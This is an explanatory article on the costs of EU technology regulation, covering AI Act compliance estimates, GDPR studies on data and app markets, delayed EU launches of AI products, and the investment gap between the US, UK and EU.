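The best-known cost figures for the AI Act are forecasts. In 2021, a study led by Andrea Renda for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a small firm like the one in Lyon, these costs could equal the pay of several engineers. The law changed considerably after the study, and nobody has been able to measure the real cost of complying with the high-risk duties because they have not started.

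The duties for the most capable models affect few companies. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed about 15 models between the European and Californian compute thresholds and three above both. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose their training compute. Even so, the typical European start-up builds on someone else's model and has none of these duties.

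Studies of the GDPR have found unfavorable effects. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones. It estimated that two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have without the law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half.

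The GDPR was partly meant to reduce the amount of data stored, and neither study estimates the value of the privacy people gained. But the studies make it hard to argue that strict data rules have no drawbacks, particularly for AI, which needs so much data.

#### Delayed launches

Europeans have also waited longer for some AI products:

| Product | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
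| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 |

All of these launches came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Google postponed Bard after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Sora launched in Britain, where the AI Act doesn't apply, at the same time as in the EU.

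The delays show that European digital law as a whole can slow a launch. They lasted months, which matters to a company competing for users but probably does little long-term harm to the people who wait. European start-ups have a stronger reason to complain if they can't use a new model that their American rivals can.

#### Investment

The difference in investment is much larger. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Britain is a useful comparison because it had left the EU and had no general AI law. The American economy was about eight times as large as the British one, but American investment was 24 times as large. The AI Act can't explain that gap, though the GDPR might explain part of it, since Britain kept a very similar law.

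Capital, energy and market size probably matter more. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States, and that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A start-up in Paris also has to deal with many languages, tax systems and sets of company law before it can sell across the EU as easily as a Californian firm sells in Texas.

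These causes are partly linked to regulation. Investors may put less money into Europe because they expect strict rules, and Draghi himself criticised the burden of EU technology law. But complying with one AI Act is easier for a growing company than complying with 27 national ones would be.

The rules for general-purpose models have not deterred all investors. Mistral, the French developer that had warned against binding rules in 2023, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Its success doesn't show whether the rules kept other start-ups from raising money. A better test would compare investment in European companies just above and just below a legal threshold, but far too few are near the 10^25 FLOP threshold.
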